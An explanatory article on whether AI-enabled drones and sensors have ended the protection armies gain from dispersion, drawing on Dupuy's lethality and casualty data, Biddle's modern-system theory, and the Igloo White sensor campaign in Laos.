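# Does AI-enabled sensing end the protection armies found in spreading out?

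## What is battlefield dispersion, and how does it protect an army?

Battlefield dispersion means spreading troops, vehicles and weapons over more ground so that any one attack hits fewer of them. Armies have relied on it increasingly since the mid-nineteenth century. As rifles, machine guns and heavy artillery replaced muskets, close formations suffered too many casualties, so soldiers moved further apart. Even as weapons improved, armies lost a smaller share of their soldiers in a day's fighting.

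This protection rested on two conditions. The enemy had trouble finding people scattered across a landscape, and his shells were more useful against larger targets than against individual soldiers. Small drones, networked sensors, software that picks out targets and cheap guided munitions put both conditions in doubt. In its *TDI Friday Read* (2018), the Dupuy Institute asked whether dispersion would keep increasing with the range and precision of weapons over the next fifty years, or whether the character of warfare would change instead. The question also matters well behind the front line. Air forces spread aircraft among airfields, and states with mobile missiles, some of them nuclear, move the launchers around so that an enemy cannot destroy them all in one strike.

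### Spacing, cover and concealment

The U.S. Army's *ATTP 3-34.39/MCRP 3-17.6A* (2010), a camouflage manual that the Army has since replaced, defines dispersal as "the deliberate deployment of soldiers and equipment over a wide area". Soldiers distinguish it from cover and concealment. Cover, such as a trench or a wall, stops or weakens a weapon's effect. Concealment prevents detection, and a bush can provide it without stopping a bullet. The U.S. Army's *TC 3-21.75* (2013), a handbook for the individual soldier, explicitly warns against confusing cover with concealment.

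The usual measure of dispersion is troop density, the number of soldiers per kilometre of front or per square kilometre. One can change without the other. A thousand soldiers who hold ten kilometres of front to a depth of five kilometres have a density of 100 per kilometre of front and 20 per square kilometre. If half of them move back so that the force is twenty kilometres deep, there are still 100 soldiers per kilometre of front, but only 5 per square kilometre. Density also depends on whether the count includes everyone or only the infantry. Both measures are averages, and troops always stand in clumps, as the military historian Trevor Dupuy pointed out.

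At the battle of Magersfontein in 1899, during the South African War, a tightly packed British force advanced on a dispersed Boer one. *Battlefield Dispersion* (Cheek, 1993), a monograph written at the US Army's staff college, describes how a British general marched 3,500 men of the Highland Brigade towards the Boer positions in a column 40 yards wide and 160 yards long, which left each man less than two square yards. The Boers had dug in along a thin line, hidden their guns and trenches, and let each rifleman choose his own target. The British bombardment beforehand did them little harm, and their rifle fire wrecked the column. British officers and men from that war reported that they had not seen a single Boer in action.

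Close order once made sense. Breaking Defense's *Army 2030* (2022) recounts that infantry in the Napoleonic Wars carried muskets that fired about three times a minute and were very inaccurate beyond a hundred yards. Men had to stand together to produce a useful volume of fire, and the enemy's poor muskets limited the losses they suffered for it. An officer could also control a line or column by voice, which is why the British still marched that way in 1899. The opposite extreme from the Highland column is two or three soldiers in a roofed hole under trees, out of sight of the next hole, and much of the front in Ukraine now looks something like that.

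The Boers combined dispersion with cover and concealment, and their horses let them leave a position that was about to come under fire. Most armies since have also combined these measures. Low losses in a dispersed force therefore do not show how much of the protection came from spacing, and some analysts think concealment has always provided most of it.

### How spacing protects

Dupuy held that armies disperse for one basic reason, to reduce the lethal effects of firepower. Woodford, in *Human Factors In Warfare*, quotes him as saying that seventeenth-century soldiers began spreading out without permission because they sensed that they were near the limit of what people can endure. Spreading out reduces the lethal effects of firepower in three ways.

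The most obvious benefit of dispersion is that **each shell burst catches fewer people**. Suppose a shell injures anyone within 20 metres. Ten soldiers standing two metres apart form a line 18 metres long, and one shell in the middle reaches all of them. If they stand 25 metres apart, the same shell reaches one or two, and an enemy who wants to hit all ten must shell a strip 225 metres long. For the same reason, *FM 3-0* (2022), the U.S. Army's main manual on operations, directs commanders to split a command post into parts far enough apart that one strike cannot destroy two of them. Once soldiers are so far apart that no burst can catch more than one, extra distance adds nothing to this form of protection.

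Dispersion also makes **each target harder to find**. An observer spots a group more easily than a lone soldier, and a small group can hide in a cellar or behind a hedge that would never conceal a company of a hundred or more. Even an enemy who has found parts of the force may be unable to tell what the whole force intends, which the U.S. Army counts as a form of deception. A column on a road has an obvious purpose and direction, whereas six vehicles in six woods might be preparing an attack, waiting in reserve or hiding.

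Lastly, **each target is less worth an expensive munition**. A camouflage manual transcribed by the website Lone Sentry defines an "unprofitable target" as one in which even a well-aimed bomb can knock out no more than one or two vehicles. Vehicles in plain view of an aircraft can still gain some protection from spacing, because the pilot has a limited number of bombs. Similar reasoning applied to unguided artillery, which needed a great many shells to be sure of destroying a small position. Cheek described the idea in terms of nineteenth-century strategy, in which generals were supposed to mass their strength at the decisive point. An army that scatters leaves the enemy no such point to strike.

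The last of these benefits depends more on the price and supply of munitions than on the distance between soldiers. According to the Hoover Institution, Ukraine was using 9,000 drones a day after four years of war. An army with that many munitions can use one against a single soldier if it can find him.

### What dispersion costs

Spreading out makes a force harder to command and supply. A commander who could once shout orders now needs radios, and an enemy can locate a transmitter even when it cannot read the coded message, so a force that scatters to avoid detection may reveal itself by communicating. The Army's remedy is to transmit briefly and seldom, which leaves subordinates to act on older information and their own judgement. Supply is harder because food, ammunition and replacements have to reach many small places, and the enemy may notice any delivery.

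Dispersion lowers morale. Cheek draws on the American military writer S. L. A. Marshall, who held that an infantryman keeps using his weapon because a comrade is near, or because he believes one is. Marshall had no measurements to support this observation, but it fits the older practice of keeping men where their officers could see them. Isolated soldiers also get less news, and rumour and panic spread more easily among them.

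Spacing weakens mutual support, the ability of neighbouring units to fire on each other's attackers. Colonel Kevin Black and two fellow officers, Tarik Fulcher and Joshua Ratta, described this in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Their regiment plays the enemy at the US Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert. Its mechanised infantry battalions already spread their platoons over defensive areas five to fifteen kilometres wide and up to twenty deep. In two exercises against brigades that were well supplied with drones, the regiment spread the platoons further apart. The platoons then struggled to bring enough fire on an attacker, and the artillery and mortars were also more scattered and could not fully make up the shortfall. The regiment had to win its positions back by repeated counterattacks. Each battalion had only two or three drone jammers and shoulder-fired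 anti-aircraft missile systems, too few for so much ground, so less important platoons went without.

Dispersion poses a further problem for an attacker, who must at some point bring his forces together. Lieutenant General Milford Beagle, whose command wrote the Army's manual, told the conference that Breaking Defense covered that dispersion was critical, but asked how scattered forces were to reunite for a decisive effect. The manual's answer is to concentrate at the lowest level and for the shortest time possible, then scatter again. *At the Other Side of the Hill* (Garnier and Néron-Bancel, 2024), a study for the French institute Ifri, shows how dangerous massing can be. In May 2022 a Russian battalion gathered to cross the Donets river at a site that a Ukrainian drone had already identified, and artillery destroyed more than 70 armoured vehicles and killed or wounded almost 500 soldiers.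 Yet three months later Ukraine was still able to assemble five brigades for its Kharkiv offensive without Russian intelligence noticing.

Cheek quotes Major William Stewart, an engineer officer of the 1960s, who described the trade-off by comparing how far a force needs to spread out with how far it can spread out and still fight. The first distance depends on the enemy's firepower and mobility, and the second on the force's own. A force is in trouble when the first distance exceeds the second.

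### From detection to strike

Modern armies describe an attack on a target as a chain of steps, which Garnier and Néron-Bancel give as "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". A sensor finds something. Someone identifies it, pinpoints its location, and tracks it if it moves. A commander or crew decides whether to attack and with what. A weapon then engages the target, and an observer assesses the damage to see whether another strike is needed. Military writers use the term "reconnaissance-strike system" when sensors, communications and weapons are linked closely enough for an army to strike soon after finding a target. Breaking any one of these links, for instance by jamming a radio or killing a drone operator, can make the attack fail.

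Drones now appear at nearly every step:

- Surveillance drones range from hand-launched machines, which a platoon uses to look over the next field, to large aircraft that can stay up for more than a day. They find and track targets, correct artillery fire and film the results.
- FPV drones are small machines that a pilot flies through a live camera picture, usually into the target with an explosive charge. They can follow a soldier into a trench, so they defeat some kinds of cover as well as dispersion.
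- Longer-range strike drones attack depots, headquarters and airfields behind the front. Some are loitering munitions, which circle until a target appears and then dive on it, and others drop their weapons and return.

Distance still protects units to some degree, because worthwhile targets are harder to identify further from the front. But a unit in the rear can no longer count on being out of reach.

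People did most of the work in this chain until recently, and some still do. One analyst watched the video, another compared it with radio intercepts, an officer chose the weapon and a pilot steered it. Software can take over parts of each job. Image recognition can flag a vehicle or a person in a video feed, so one analyst can cover more feeds. Other programs merge a radio bearing, a heat image and a drone sighting into a single location, or rank targets and propose a weapon for each. Terminal guidance steers the munition over the last stretch of flight, which helps when jamming has cut the pilot's link.

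Software's part in the danger so far is easy to overstate. *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that two years into the full-scale war most drones in Ukraine still had human pilots and were not broadly networked together. Large numbers of cheap, human-piloted drones had already changed the fighting. Automation matters most where human attention is scarce, and dispersion demands a lot of the enemy's attention, because finding a hundred soldiers spread across fifty places takes many more searches than finding them in one.

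### Two versions of the claim

The argument that sensing has ended the protection of dispersion comes in two versions. In the strong version, further dispersion no longer reduces losses, because the enemy finds each soldier wherever he is and has a munition to spare for him. In the weak version, further dispersion still reduces losses, but it either reduces them by less than it used to or stops the army from doing its job.

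The strong version of the claim, that spreading out further would no longer add protection, is older than the drones. In 1969 General William Westmoreland predicted battlefields on which computers and data links would let an army locate, track and destroy its enemy almost at once. Cheek took up the prediction in 1993 and concluded that in such conditions every man could become a decisive point and even a dispersed force would face annihilation. He added that the same weapons would be far more devastating to a massed force. Even under the strong version, then, a battalion in scattered holes would be safer than one in column.

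A writer in Small Wars Journal proposes a "dispersion paradox", in which constant AI-enabled surveillance makes spreading out harmful because isolated soldiers remain exposed for longer. The writer's main evidence is that small Russian assault teams suffered very heavy losses in late 2025. Those losses alone don't prove the claim, since larger groups attacking over the same ground might have lost even more.

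Black, Fulcher and Ratta hold the weak version. They report that reconnaissance drones passed the locations of their vehicles directly to strike drones, which could then hit the vehicles however widely they were spread. They nonetheless judge dispersion "still useful", though past its point of greatest value. They are experienced officers judging simulated combat in open desert, where vehicles have few places to hide. In *Dispersion as Uncertainty* (2026), Colonel Benjamin Buchholz likewise argues that AI-enabled targeting has made spacing less effective. He wants forces to use deception and control of radio emissions, as well as distance, to confuse the enemy about what each target is and what it is worth. The version printed in a Taiwanese navy journal includes a caution that too much dispersion damages a force's own command and coordination.

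Others doubt that much has changed. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Back In the Trenches* (2023) that artillery in Ukraine continued long-standing trends, and that dispersion, cover and concealment remained the most important responses to new weapons. A contributor to War on the Rocks argues that the mass of drones has made hiding and scattering decisive. A 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper argues instead that the trends in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural shift in how wars are fought. Dispersion could still be useful after such a revolution, just as spacing became more valuable when the machine gun transformed war.

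If the strong version is right, an army gains nothing by thinning its lines further and should put its effort into shooting down drones, blinding sensors, digging, or sending machines in place of people. If the weak version is right, it should keep its soldiers apart and look for the distance beyond which added safety isn't worth the lost fighting power. That distance will differ between a platoon holding a wood and a brigade crossing a river.

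The two versions also require different evidence. Testing the strong version requires comparing losses among more and less dispersed troops who face similar surveillance and weapons. Testing the weak version also requires measuring whether the dispersed force could still hold its ground or take the enemy's. An army might keep most of its soldiers alive by scattering them but lose the war because it could never bring them together.

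## How far did armies spread out, and did their losses fall?

Armies spread out, and they lost a smaller share of their men in each day of fighting. A force of 100,000 covered about 20 square kilometres in the Napoleonic Wars and about 3,500 in the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. An American division in action lost about 13 per cent of its strength a day in the Civil War and little more than 1 per cent in the Second World War. It is much harder to show that spreading out caused the fall in losses, because armies changed in many other ways over the same period and rarely recorded how far apart the men under fire were.

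### A wider and much deeper battlefield

Most of the figures come from Trevor Dupuy and the organisations he founded. *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, 1964), a study he directed for the US Army, contains early estimates. The table below uses revised estimates from *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986). They cover all troops in a force of 100,000, not only the infantry. The rounded figures for men per kilometre are 100,000 divided by the width of the front.

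| Period | Front (km) | Depth (km) | Men per km of front | Men per square km | Area per man (antiquity = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 6.7 | 0.15 | 15,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 8.1 | 2.5 | 12,400 | 4,970 | 20 |
| American Civil War | 8.6 | 3 | 11,700 | 3,883 | 26 |
| First World War | 14.3 | 17.3 | 7,000 | 404 | 248 |
| Second World War | 48 | 57 | 2,100 | 36 | 2,750 |
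| 1973 war | 54 | 65 | 1,900 | 29 | 3,500 |

Armies spread out much more in depth than in width. Between Napoleon's time and the Second World War, the front held by a force of the same size became six times as wide, but the force became 23 times as deep. The number of men per kilometre of front therefore fell by a factor of six, and the number per square kilometre by a factor of nearly 140. Much of the drop per square kilometre reflects guns, supply units and reserves tens of kilometres behind the fighting, so the Second World War average of 27,500 square metres per man does not measure how far apart riflemen were at the front.

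The area figures are also rough. For the Napoleonic Wars and the Civil War, the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization (HERO) studied eight battles from each and worked out the troops' positions from maps and accounts. It had no time to do the same for the world wars, so it took those areas from an article by the engineer officer William Stewart. Stewart's area for a Second World War corps is about 4,500 square kilometres, compared with 2,750 in the 1986 handbook.

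Individual units varied far more than these averages suggest. The Dupuy Institute's *Density of Deployment in Ukraine* lists men per kilometre of front in various battles, again counting whole units. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Somme, the British 8th Division attacked with 8,071 men per kilometre against the Germans' 2,000. Two weeks later, part of the British Fourth Army attacked with 10,000. Just before the battle of Kursk in July 1943, German formations had between 467 and 6,086. Attackers in the 1973 war had between 444 and 4,900, and densities in the 1991 Gulf War ranged from 89 to 1,200.

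At Kursk, the densest German formation had thirteen times as many men per kilometre as the thinnest, mainly because the Germans massed where they meant to break through. Geography also mattered, because an army with a long line to hold has to thin out whatever weapons it faces. In the Second World War, armies often had about 2,000 men per kilometre on the Western Front and a little over 1,000 on the Eastern Front, although the weapons on the two fronts were broadly similar.

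### Weighing weapons against dispersion

HERO wanted to know whether armies had spread out as fast as weapons improved, so it needed a single scale for weapons from the sword to the atomic bomb. Its theoretical lethality index estimates how much harm a weapon could do in an hour under ideal conditions. For most weapons, HERO multiplied six numbers:

index = strikes per hour × targets per strike × chance that a hit disables × range factor × accuracy × reliability

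The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the range in thousands of yards. HERO says it chose this scaling "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively".

The American 105 mm howitzer of the Second World War shows how the index works. It could fire 100 shells an hour, and each burst covered 6,750 square feet. HERO assumed a crowd with one man per four square feet, so one shell could hit about 1,690 men. The howitzer's range of 12,000 yards gave it a range factor of 4.46. HERO put the chance of disabling a man within the burst at 1, accuracy at 0.9 and reliability at 0.95. Multiplying the rate of fire, the men hit per shell and these four factors gives an index of about 644,000, compared with 20 for a sword and 778 for a magazine rifle of 1903.

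Most of the howitzer's score comes from that hypothetical crowd. If troops were spread evenly at the handbook's Napoleonic density, the same burst would cover about three men. At the Second World War density, it would take an average of 44 randomly falling shells to cover one man. Real gunners did better because soldiers stood in clumps and gunners aimed where they expected to find them.

Dupuy later allowed for spacing by dividing the theoretical index by a dispersion factor. Cheek describes the result, the operational lethality index, as a measure of a weapon's effect on a dispersed battlefield. The Dupuy Institute traces both indices to the 1964 study, but HERO calculated only the theoretical one that year. The last column of the table above gives approximate dispersion factors, although one of Dupuy's later combat models used a rounder figure of 3,000 for the Second World War.

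The 1986 handbook rescored the howitzer, giving it a theoretical index of 657,215. Dividing by 2,750 to allow for dispersion gives an operational index of 239. The handbook gives a French twelve-pounder cannon of the late eighteenth century a theoretical index of 940, which falls to 47 when divided by 20 for dispersion. The howitzer is about 700 times as lethal as the cannon in theory, but only about five times as lethal after allowing for dispersion.

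Even a factor of five may be too high. HERO estimated that a Napoleonic twelve-pounder caused about 24 casualties in a battle, which usually lasted about a day, and that a 105 mm howitzer caused about 20 in a day of intensive combat. If these estimates are right, changes in how armies fought cancelled the howitzer's entire theoretical advantage. The estimate for the cannon is weak, however, because HERO assumed that cannon and muskets had caused equal numbers of casualties. The scoring is also unstable, since HERO's 1964 index for the same cannon was 3,970, more than four times the later figure.

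The divisor makes less sense for rifles than for shells. A shell hits fewer men when they stand further apart, but a rifle bullet usually hits only one man however close his neighbours are. Yet the method divides both scores by the same number, so the 1903 rifle ends up with an operational index of 0.18 and the eighteenth-century flintlock with about 2. Such a large reduction for rifles is defensible only if the divisor also accounts for targets being further away, harder to see or behind cover, which would mean it measures much more than spacing.

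HERO also added up the indices of all the weapons in a force of 100,000, which came to 5.5 million points for a Napoleonic army, 14.3 million for a Civil War army, 233 million for a First World War corps and 1,281 million for a Second World War corps. The Napoleonic army and the Second World War corps each occupied about 1.4 square miles for every million points, while the Civil War army occupied 0.7 and the First World War corps 0.6. HERO concluded that soldiers in the Civil War and the First World War had not yet spread out enough for the weapons they faced.

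Armies in the First World War were also too spread out for their units to help one another. Reserves marching at two miles an hour needed eight and a half hours to cross a corps area. In the other three wars, reserves could cross one in less than four hours, though in the last of those wars they did it by truck. HERO thought this explained why breakthroughs were so hard to achieve and, once achieved, so hard to stop. It proposed that a force should have at least one square mile per million points of lethality, and that its reserves should be able to reach any part of that area within about four hours.

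Four wars are weak evidence for such a rule, and HERO had decided beforehand which two showed weapons and tactics in balance. It called its calculations "relatively crude and tentative". The finding about reserves is more reliable because it depends on marching speeds and distances, not on the lethality scores. It also fits Dupuy and colleagues' explanation for the Second World War, when armies spread out much further although, in their view, weapons had not become much more lethal. They argued that trucks let commanders thin their lines without fearing that an enemy would break through before help arrived.

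### Losses by the day and by the year

The handbook's figures for US armies show the fall in losses most clearly. The first percentage column covers divisions while in action, and the second covers all ground combat troops in the theatre of war.

| War | Losses per day in action | Losses per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican War, 1846–48 | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Civil War, 1861–65 | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| First World War, 1918 | 4.0% | 52.9% |
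| Second World War, 1942–45 | 1.2% | 17.8% |
| Korean War, 1950–53 | 0.9% | 14.7% |

Daily losses in 1918 were less than a third of the Civil War rate, but yearly losses were more than twice as high because the fighting went on day after day. Earlier battles had usually lasted a day or less, with weeks or months between them. The Soviet army fared even worse in the Second World War. Dupuy and colleagues put its losses at 88 per cent of its strength per year, against 63 per cent for the Russian army in the First World War, although the estimated daily rate in action had fallen from 6 to 3.5 per cent.

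A daily rate also depends on what counts as a day of battle. Nearly all the killing in a Napoleonic battle happened within a few hours, whereas a modern engagement may last a week and include quiet spells. HERO looked at some of the worst days separately and found that heavily engaged American units lost about 20.5 per cent of their men per day in the Meuse-Argonne offensive of October 1918, and about 18 per cent in Normandy in 1944, for very short periods. Napoleonic armies typically lost 15 per cent of their men in a battle they won and 20 per cent in a defeat. The comparison is uneven because the modern figures cover only the hardest-hit units, while the Napoleonic ones are averages for whole armies. Still, on their worst days, the units doing the close fighting in Normandy lost about as large a share of their men as a Napoleonic army lost in a battle.

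Part of the fall came from a change in the makeup of the force. HERO's typical force of 100,000 had about 73,000 riflemen in the Civil War, 45,000 in 1918 and 31,000 in the Second World War, as more of its members drove trucks, served guns or repaired equipment. If riflemen had suffered all the casualties and each had run the same risk in the Civil War and the Second World War, the force's losses would still have fallen by more than half. The recorded fall was about elevenfold, so this cannot be the full explanation, but nobody can say how much safer riflemen became without separate casualty figures for them.

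The decline in losses seems to have slowed or stopped after 1945. The Dupuy Institute quotes Dupuy as saying that losses of men and tanks in the 1973 war were similar to those in intensive battles of the Second World War. His handbook gives much higher average daily losses for the armies of 1967 and 1973 than for those of the Second World War, though wars that last only days or weeks have few quiet days to lower the average. According to the handbook, a war in Europe in the late 1980s might also have begun with nearly twice as much lethality per square metre as the Second World War, but armies were expected to spread out further once fighting began.

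### Was dispersion the cause?

The most thorough test came from within Dupuy's own circle. Christopher Lawrence (1996), in *The Effects of Dispersion on Combat*, examined 605 engagements from 1600 onwards. Lawrence, who now heads the Dupuy Institute, used men per kilometre of front because he could identify a unit's left and right edges but often not its rear. He tentatively divided the record into four periods:

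- From 1600 to 1815, density stayed roughly constant and battles were short and bloody. Something other than firepower determined how closely men stood.
- From 1816 to 1905, armies spread out slightly faster than weapons improved, and daily losses fell.
- From 1912 to 1920, fronts became continuous and battles long. Dispersion still grew slightly faster than lethality.
- From 1937 onwards, density was far lower. Dispersion had jumped well ahead of lethality by the start of this period and then grew at about the same rate.

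The end of the first period is uncertain. Lawrence puts it at 1815 in his conclusions, but elsewhere in the article he finds that density was roughly constant through the American Civil War.

Lawrence, like Dupuy, found a long decline in daily losses, but they disagree about when it began. Dupuy's chart shows losses falling from 1600, with two interruptions in the nineteenth century. Lawrence found them level until the Napoleonic Wars and falling steadily afterwards. They also disagree about the Civil War. According to the handbook, casualty rates doubled in the wars of the 1860s, when the rifled musket and its pointed bullet reached the battlefield. Lawrence found lower daily losses in the Civil War than in the Napoleonic Wars. In HERO's sixteen battles, the percentage lost was almost the same for both wars, but HERO counted losses per battle rather than per day, and Civil War battles lasted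 longer.

Spacing alone does not easily explain casualties in the Civil War or the world wars. By Lawrence's measure, Civil War soldiers stood as close together as soldiers had under Napoleon and faced a better rifle, yet they suffered fewer casualties per day. From the First World War to the Second, density per kilometre changed by a factor of only a little over 1.5, but losses changed by much more. Lawrence tried squaring the change in density, which is roughly equivalent to Dupuy's use of area, and still could not account for the difference in losses.

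Lawrence then tried to predict casualties from dispersion, using a formula he built from the historical densities, but it did not fit the engagements. Sorting the battles by length did not help, nor did looking only at single-day battles. He reviewed the work of another analyst who had used the database and asked a researcher at the RAND Corporation, but neither had noticed a correlation. Lawrence concluded that any correlation would be too hard to find with a casual search of the data. In 1964, HERO had plotted density against the deadliness of weapons in its sixteen battles and also found no clear pattern.

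This failure does not prove that spacing is useless. Commanders pack troops into the sectors where they expect the hardest fighting, which is also where the enemy concentrates fire, and thin them out where they expect little to happen. Within a single war, a unit's density may therefore reflect its task more than its protection. The database was not built to compare units that differed only in their spacing.

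The dispersion factor of 3,000 for the Second World War almost certainly means 30,000 square metres per man, not 30,000 men per square kilometre, as Lawrence's article has it. His reading would make those armies six times as dense as Napoleon's. Dupuy allowed ten square metres for each soldier of antiquity, and 3,000 times ten is 30,000, close to the handbook's 27,500. Dupuy's own chart, described in The Dupuy Institute's *Dispersion versus Lethality*, also uses square metres per man. Lawrence's own average of 2,992 men per kilometre of front, which he saw as support for the factor, measures something different and is close to 3,000 only by chance.

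Lawrence preferred the term "casualty reduction efforts" for dispersion, longer engagement ranges and individual use of cover and concealment. When he writes that "dispersion" outpaced lethality before the Second World War, he often means all three. Each makes the others easier, since soldiers who are spread out can choose their own cover and can shoot from further away when they are behind it. Lawrence wrote the chance of being hit as a sum of the three, each multiplied by a constant, but he had no values for the constants. A colleague applying one of Dupuy's models to First World War battles multiplied casualties by four, a number he chose from experience.

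Yigit (2000), in *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, was more confident that dispersion reduced losses. He analysed 660 battles between 1600 and 1982, found that daily losses fell as dispersion grew, and named dispersion as a reason. But he had depth figures for only six wars, and two trends that move in opposite directions for two centuries will correlate whether or not one causes the other. His data came from a US Army agency for which HERO had built the original version of Lawrence's database, so his study and Lawrence's probably cover many of the same battles.

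### Instinct, doctrine and the modern system

Accounts of why armies spread out differ on how much of it was planned. James Schneider, a theorist at the US Army's staff college, examined why losses fell in a 1987 article on what he called the empty battlefield, where thousands of men fight but an observer sees almost nobody. In a passage that Cheek quotes, he wrote that man spread out "to save himself from annihilation in combat", and did so unknowingly. On this view, soldiers under fire moved apart and survived more often, and their armies wrote the rules for it afterwards.

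The German army deliberately changed its defensive method in the winter of 1916–17. On the Somme, German commanders had crowded men into the forward trenches, where British artillery killed them in great numbers. The high command's new doctrine reduced the front trench to a line of outposts and moved the main defence to a zone further back. There, small groups with machine guns held shell holes and concrete shelters, and whole divisions waited behind them to counterattack. In April 1917 a French offensive on the Aisne took forward positions but stalled deeper in the defence. At Arras in the same month, a German army that had left its reserves too far back quickly lost important ground to the British. The doctrine could fail when reserves were in the wrong place, much as HERO's rule about them would suggest.

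The Germans also changed how they attacked. HERO dates the full absorption of the machine gun, the magazine rifle and quick-firing artillery into tactics to 1918, when German infantry advanced in small teams with mixed weapons. Stephen Biddle built a general theory on these changes in *Military Power* (2004). He argued that since 1918 survival under heavy fire has depended on a set of methods he calls the modern system, which work only in combination. For small units these are cover, concealment, dispersion, suppression, independent movement and combined arms, the use of infantry, tanks, artillery and other weapons together. For larger forces he added depth, reserves and the ability to concentrate at a chosen place.

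In Biddle's theory, dispersion by itself does little to protect an attacker. A machine gun can still pick off men crossing an open field fifty metres apart. Dispersion helps because small groups are easier to hide. They can seldom stay hidden all the way to the enemy, so during each rush their own artillery and machine guns must fire at the defenders to make them take cover. This suppression requires close timing between units that are now far apart, and Biddle argued that many armies lack the training or the trust in junior leaders to manage it.

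He supported the theory with case studies, statistics and computer simulation. In March 1918 the Germans used these methods to break through a British defence that had too many men too far forward. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen, in Operation Goodwood, with far more tanks and heavy bombers than the Germans, but a deep German defence stopped them. In 1991 Iraqi armoured units fought from badly prepared positions in open desert, and American tanks destroyed them with very few losses. The Gulf War also had some of the lowest troop densities in the Dupuy Institute's records, but low density did not protect the Iraqis, whose vehicles were easy to see and hit.

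Artillery offers an example that does not depend on Biddle's theory. Dupuy and colleagues describe how riflemen in the 1860s could hit gunners on the next ridge, and the share of casualties caused by artillery fell from nearly half to about a tenth. The field telephone later let an observer direct guns hidden behind a hill, and artillery then caused more than half of the casualties in both world wars. Gunners had become safer mainly by moving behind hills, and spreading out had contributed little.

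Biddle's account explains why density predicts losses poorly, but it is hard to test. An army that coordinates scattered units well is usually better trained and led in other ways too, so its low losses may owe as much to general competence as to any particular method. Analysts who know the outcome may also be inclined to credit surviving armies with using the modern system. A fair test would require a record, made before the outcome was known, of how each unit was spaced, what cover it had and who was firing in its support. Dupuy's and Lawrence's figures include almost none of this information.

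## Did earlier attempts to see the whole battlefield succeed?

No earlier attempt let an army reliably find and destroy an enemy who was both scattered and hidden. The United States tried in Laos, Kosovo and Afghanistan, and each time enemies who spread out under trees, in villages or among rocks kept much of their force. The same methods worked better against troops who massed, stood in the open or had to cross a small, known area. Some causes of failure, such as the shortage of sensors and guided weapons, are much less severe today.

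### Westmoreland's forecast

William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff, forecast an "automated battlefield" in a speech on 14 October 1969 (Congressional Record, 1969). The forecast grew out of his four years commanding American forces in Vietnam. His troops there, he said, had plenty of firepower and helicopters but often could not find anyone to use them against. The enemy tended to choose when to fight and then slipped away into the jungle, across a border or underground.

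His answer was almost instant targeting. Sensors would watch whole combat areas around the clock, and weapons would almost always hit with the first round. An army that always knew where its enemy was would no longer need large forces to pin the enemy down. He thought all this was at most ten years away.

He also linked the forecast to dispersion, noting that more than 140,000 men had crowded into less than three miles of front at Waterloo and that armies had spread out since. But he still wanted mobile troops on the automated battlefield, partly to herd the enemy into "the most lucrative target". Even in his forecast, then, the weapons would be most effective against an enemy that had been forced to bunch up.

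### The sensor barrier in Laos

The United States created an early version of this battlefield along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads and paths through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the south. The White House seldom let aircraft attack the supplies while they were concentrated in North Vietnam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ho Chi Minh Trail* explains that the North Vietnamese had split them into small loads for trucks, bicycles and porters by the time they reached the trail. Igloo White, the US Air Force's system for finding this traffic, began operating in late 1967 and guided a series of bombing campaigns from 1968 to 1972.

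Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) describes how the system worked. Aircraft dropped battery-powered sensors in strings along the roads. Seismic sensors stuck in the ground and picked up vibration. Acoustic sensors, some hanging from trees by their parachutes, picked up engines and voices. The signals were too weak to travel far, so an aircraft circled day and night to relay them to a surveillance centre in Thailand, where computers matched each signal to a place on the map. When the sensors along a road went off in sequence, analysts could work out a convoy's speed and direction and predict where it would be when the bombers arrived. Aircraft could sometimes arrive in five minutes.

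The analysts never saw the trucks. Air Force General William Evans explained in 1971 that the sensors could not fix a truck's exact position, so aircraft spread their munitions over the stretch of road where it was likely to be. Igloo White was therefore a modern way of directing area fire, and spacing the trucks apart still gave them some protection. The most effective weapon on the trail was the AC-130 gunship, a converted transport plane whose crew mostly found their own targets with infrared and low-light cameras.

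*The War against Trucks*, an official Air Force history (Nalty 2005), reports that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. Many officials doubted the total. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut pilots' claims by an arbitrary 75 per cent, and Senate staff pointed out that the claims for a single year exceeded the number of trucks thought to be in all of North Vietnam.

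The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later defended the claims, arguing that they roughly matched North Vietnam's truck imports. Nalty's figures only partly support him. North Vietnam acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. The Air Force claimed close to that number in the first dry season, 6,000, but 10,000 in the second. Mechanics could have repaired some of the damaged trucks, so the two totals need not agree. Orders rose sharply in 1971, but Nalty thinks North Vietnam was more likely preparing for losses in its coming offensive than replacing trucks it had already lost.

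The amount of cargo that got through mattered more than the number of trucks hit. Thomas Thayer, who had run a Pentagon office that analysed the war, estimated that more than two-thirds of the supplies that started down the trail reached the battlefield. George Keegan, an Air Force intelligence chief during the first campaigns, thought air power had impeded only 10 to 15 per cent of the enemy's supplies. In March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the south with tanks that had come down the trail undetected.

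C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at the Air Force's Pacific headquarters, investigated this failure and blamed gaps in coverage rather than faulty sensors. Igloo White monitored the roads the Air Force knew about, but there were many others. The trail may eventually have included 12,000 miles of roads and paths, while the network of 1970–71 had little more than 800 seismic and acoustic sensors, whose batteries lasted only weeks. Sturdevant thought that a much denser network, with enough people and machines to process its signals, could have detected the build-up but would have cost too much. The existing system had cost about $2 billion to set up, including guided bombs and modified aircraft, and about $200 million a year to run.

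The North Vietnamese also worked to defeat the system. They hid the roads so well under trees and woven branches that by 1973 a truck could drive the length of the trail and come into the open only at river crossings. Their gunners shot down more than 150 aircraft in the four dry-season campaigns and forced others to search from higher up, where the aircraft's sensors worked less well. Convoys ran at dusk, after the day bombers had left and before it was dark enough for the gunships. A North Vietnamese general said his men could recognise an aircraft dropping sensors, which let them search for the devices and destroy them, avoid them, or perhaps play them recordings of truck noise.

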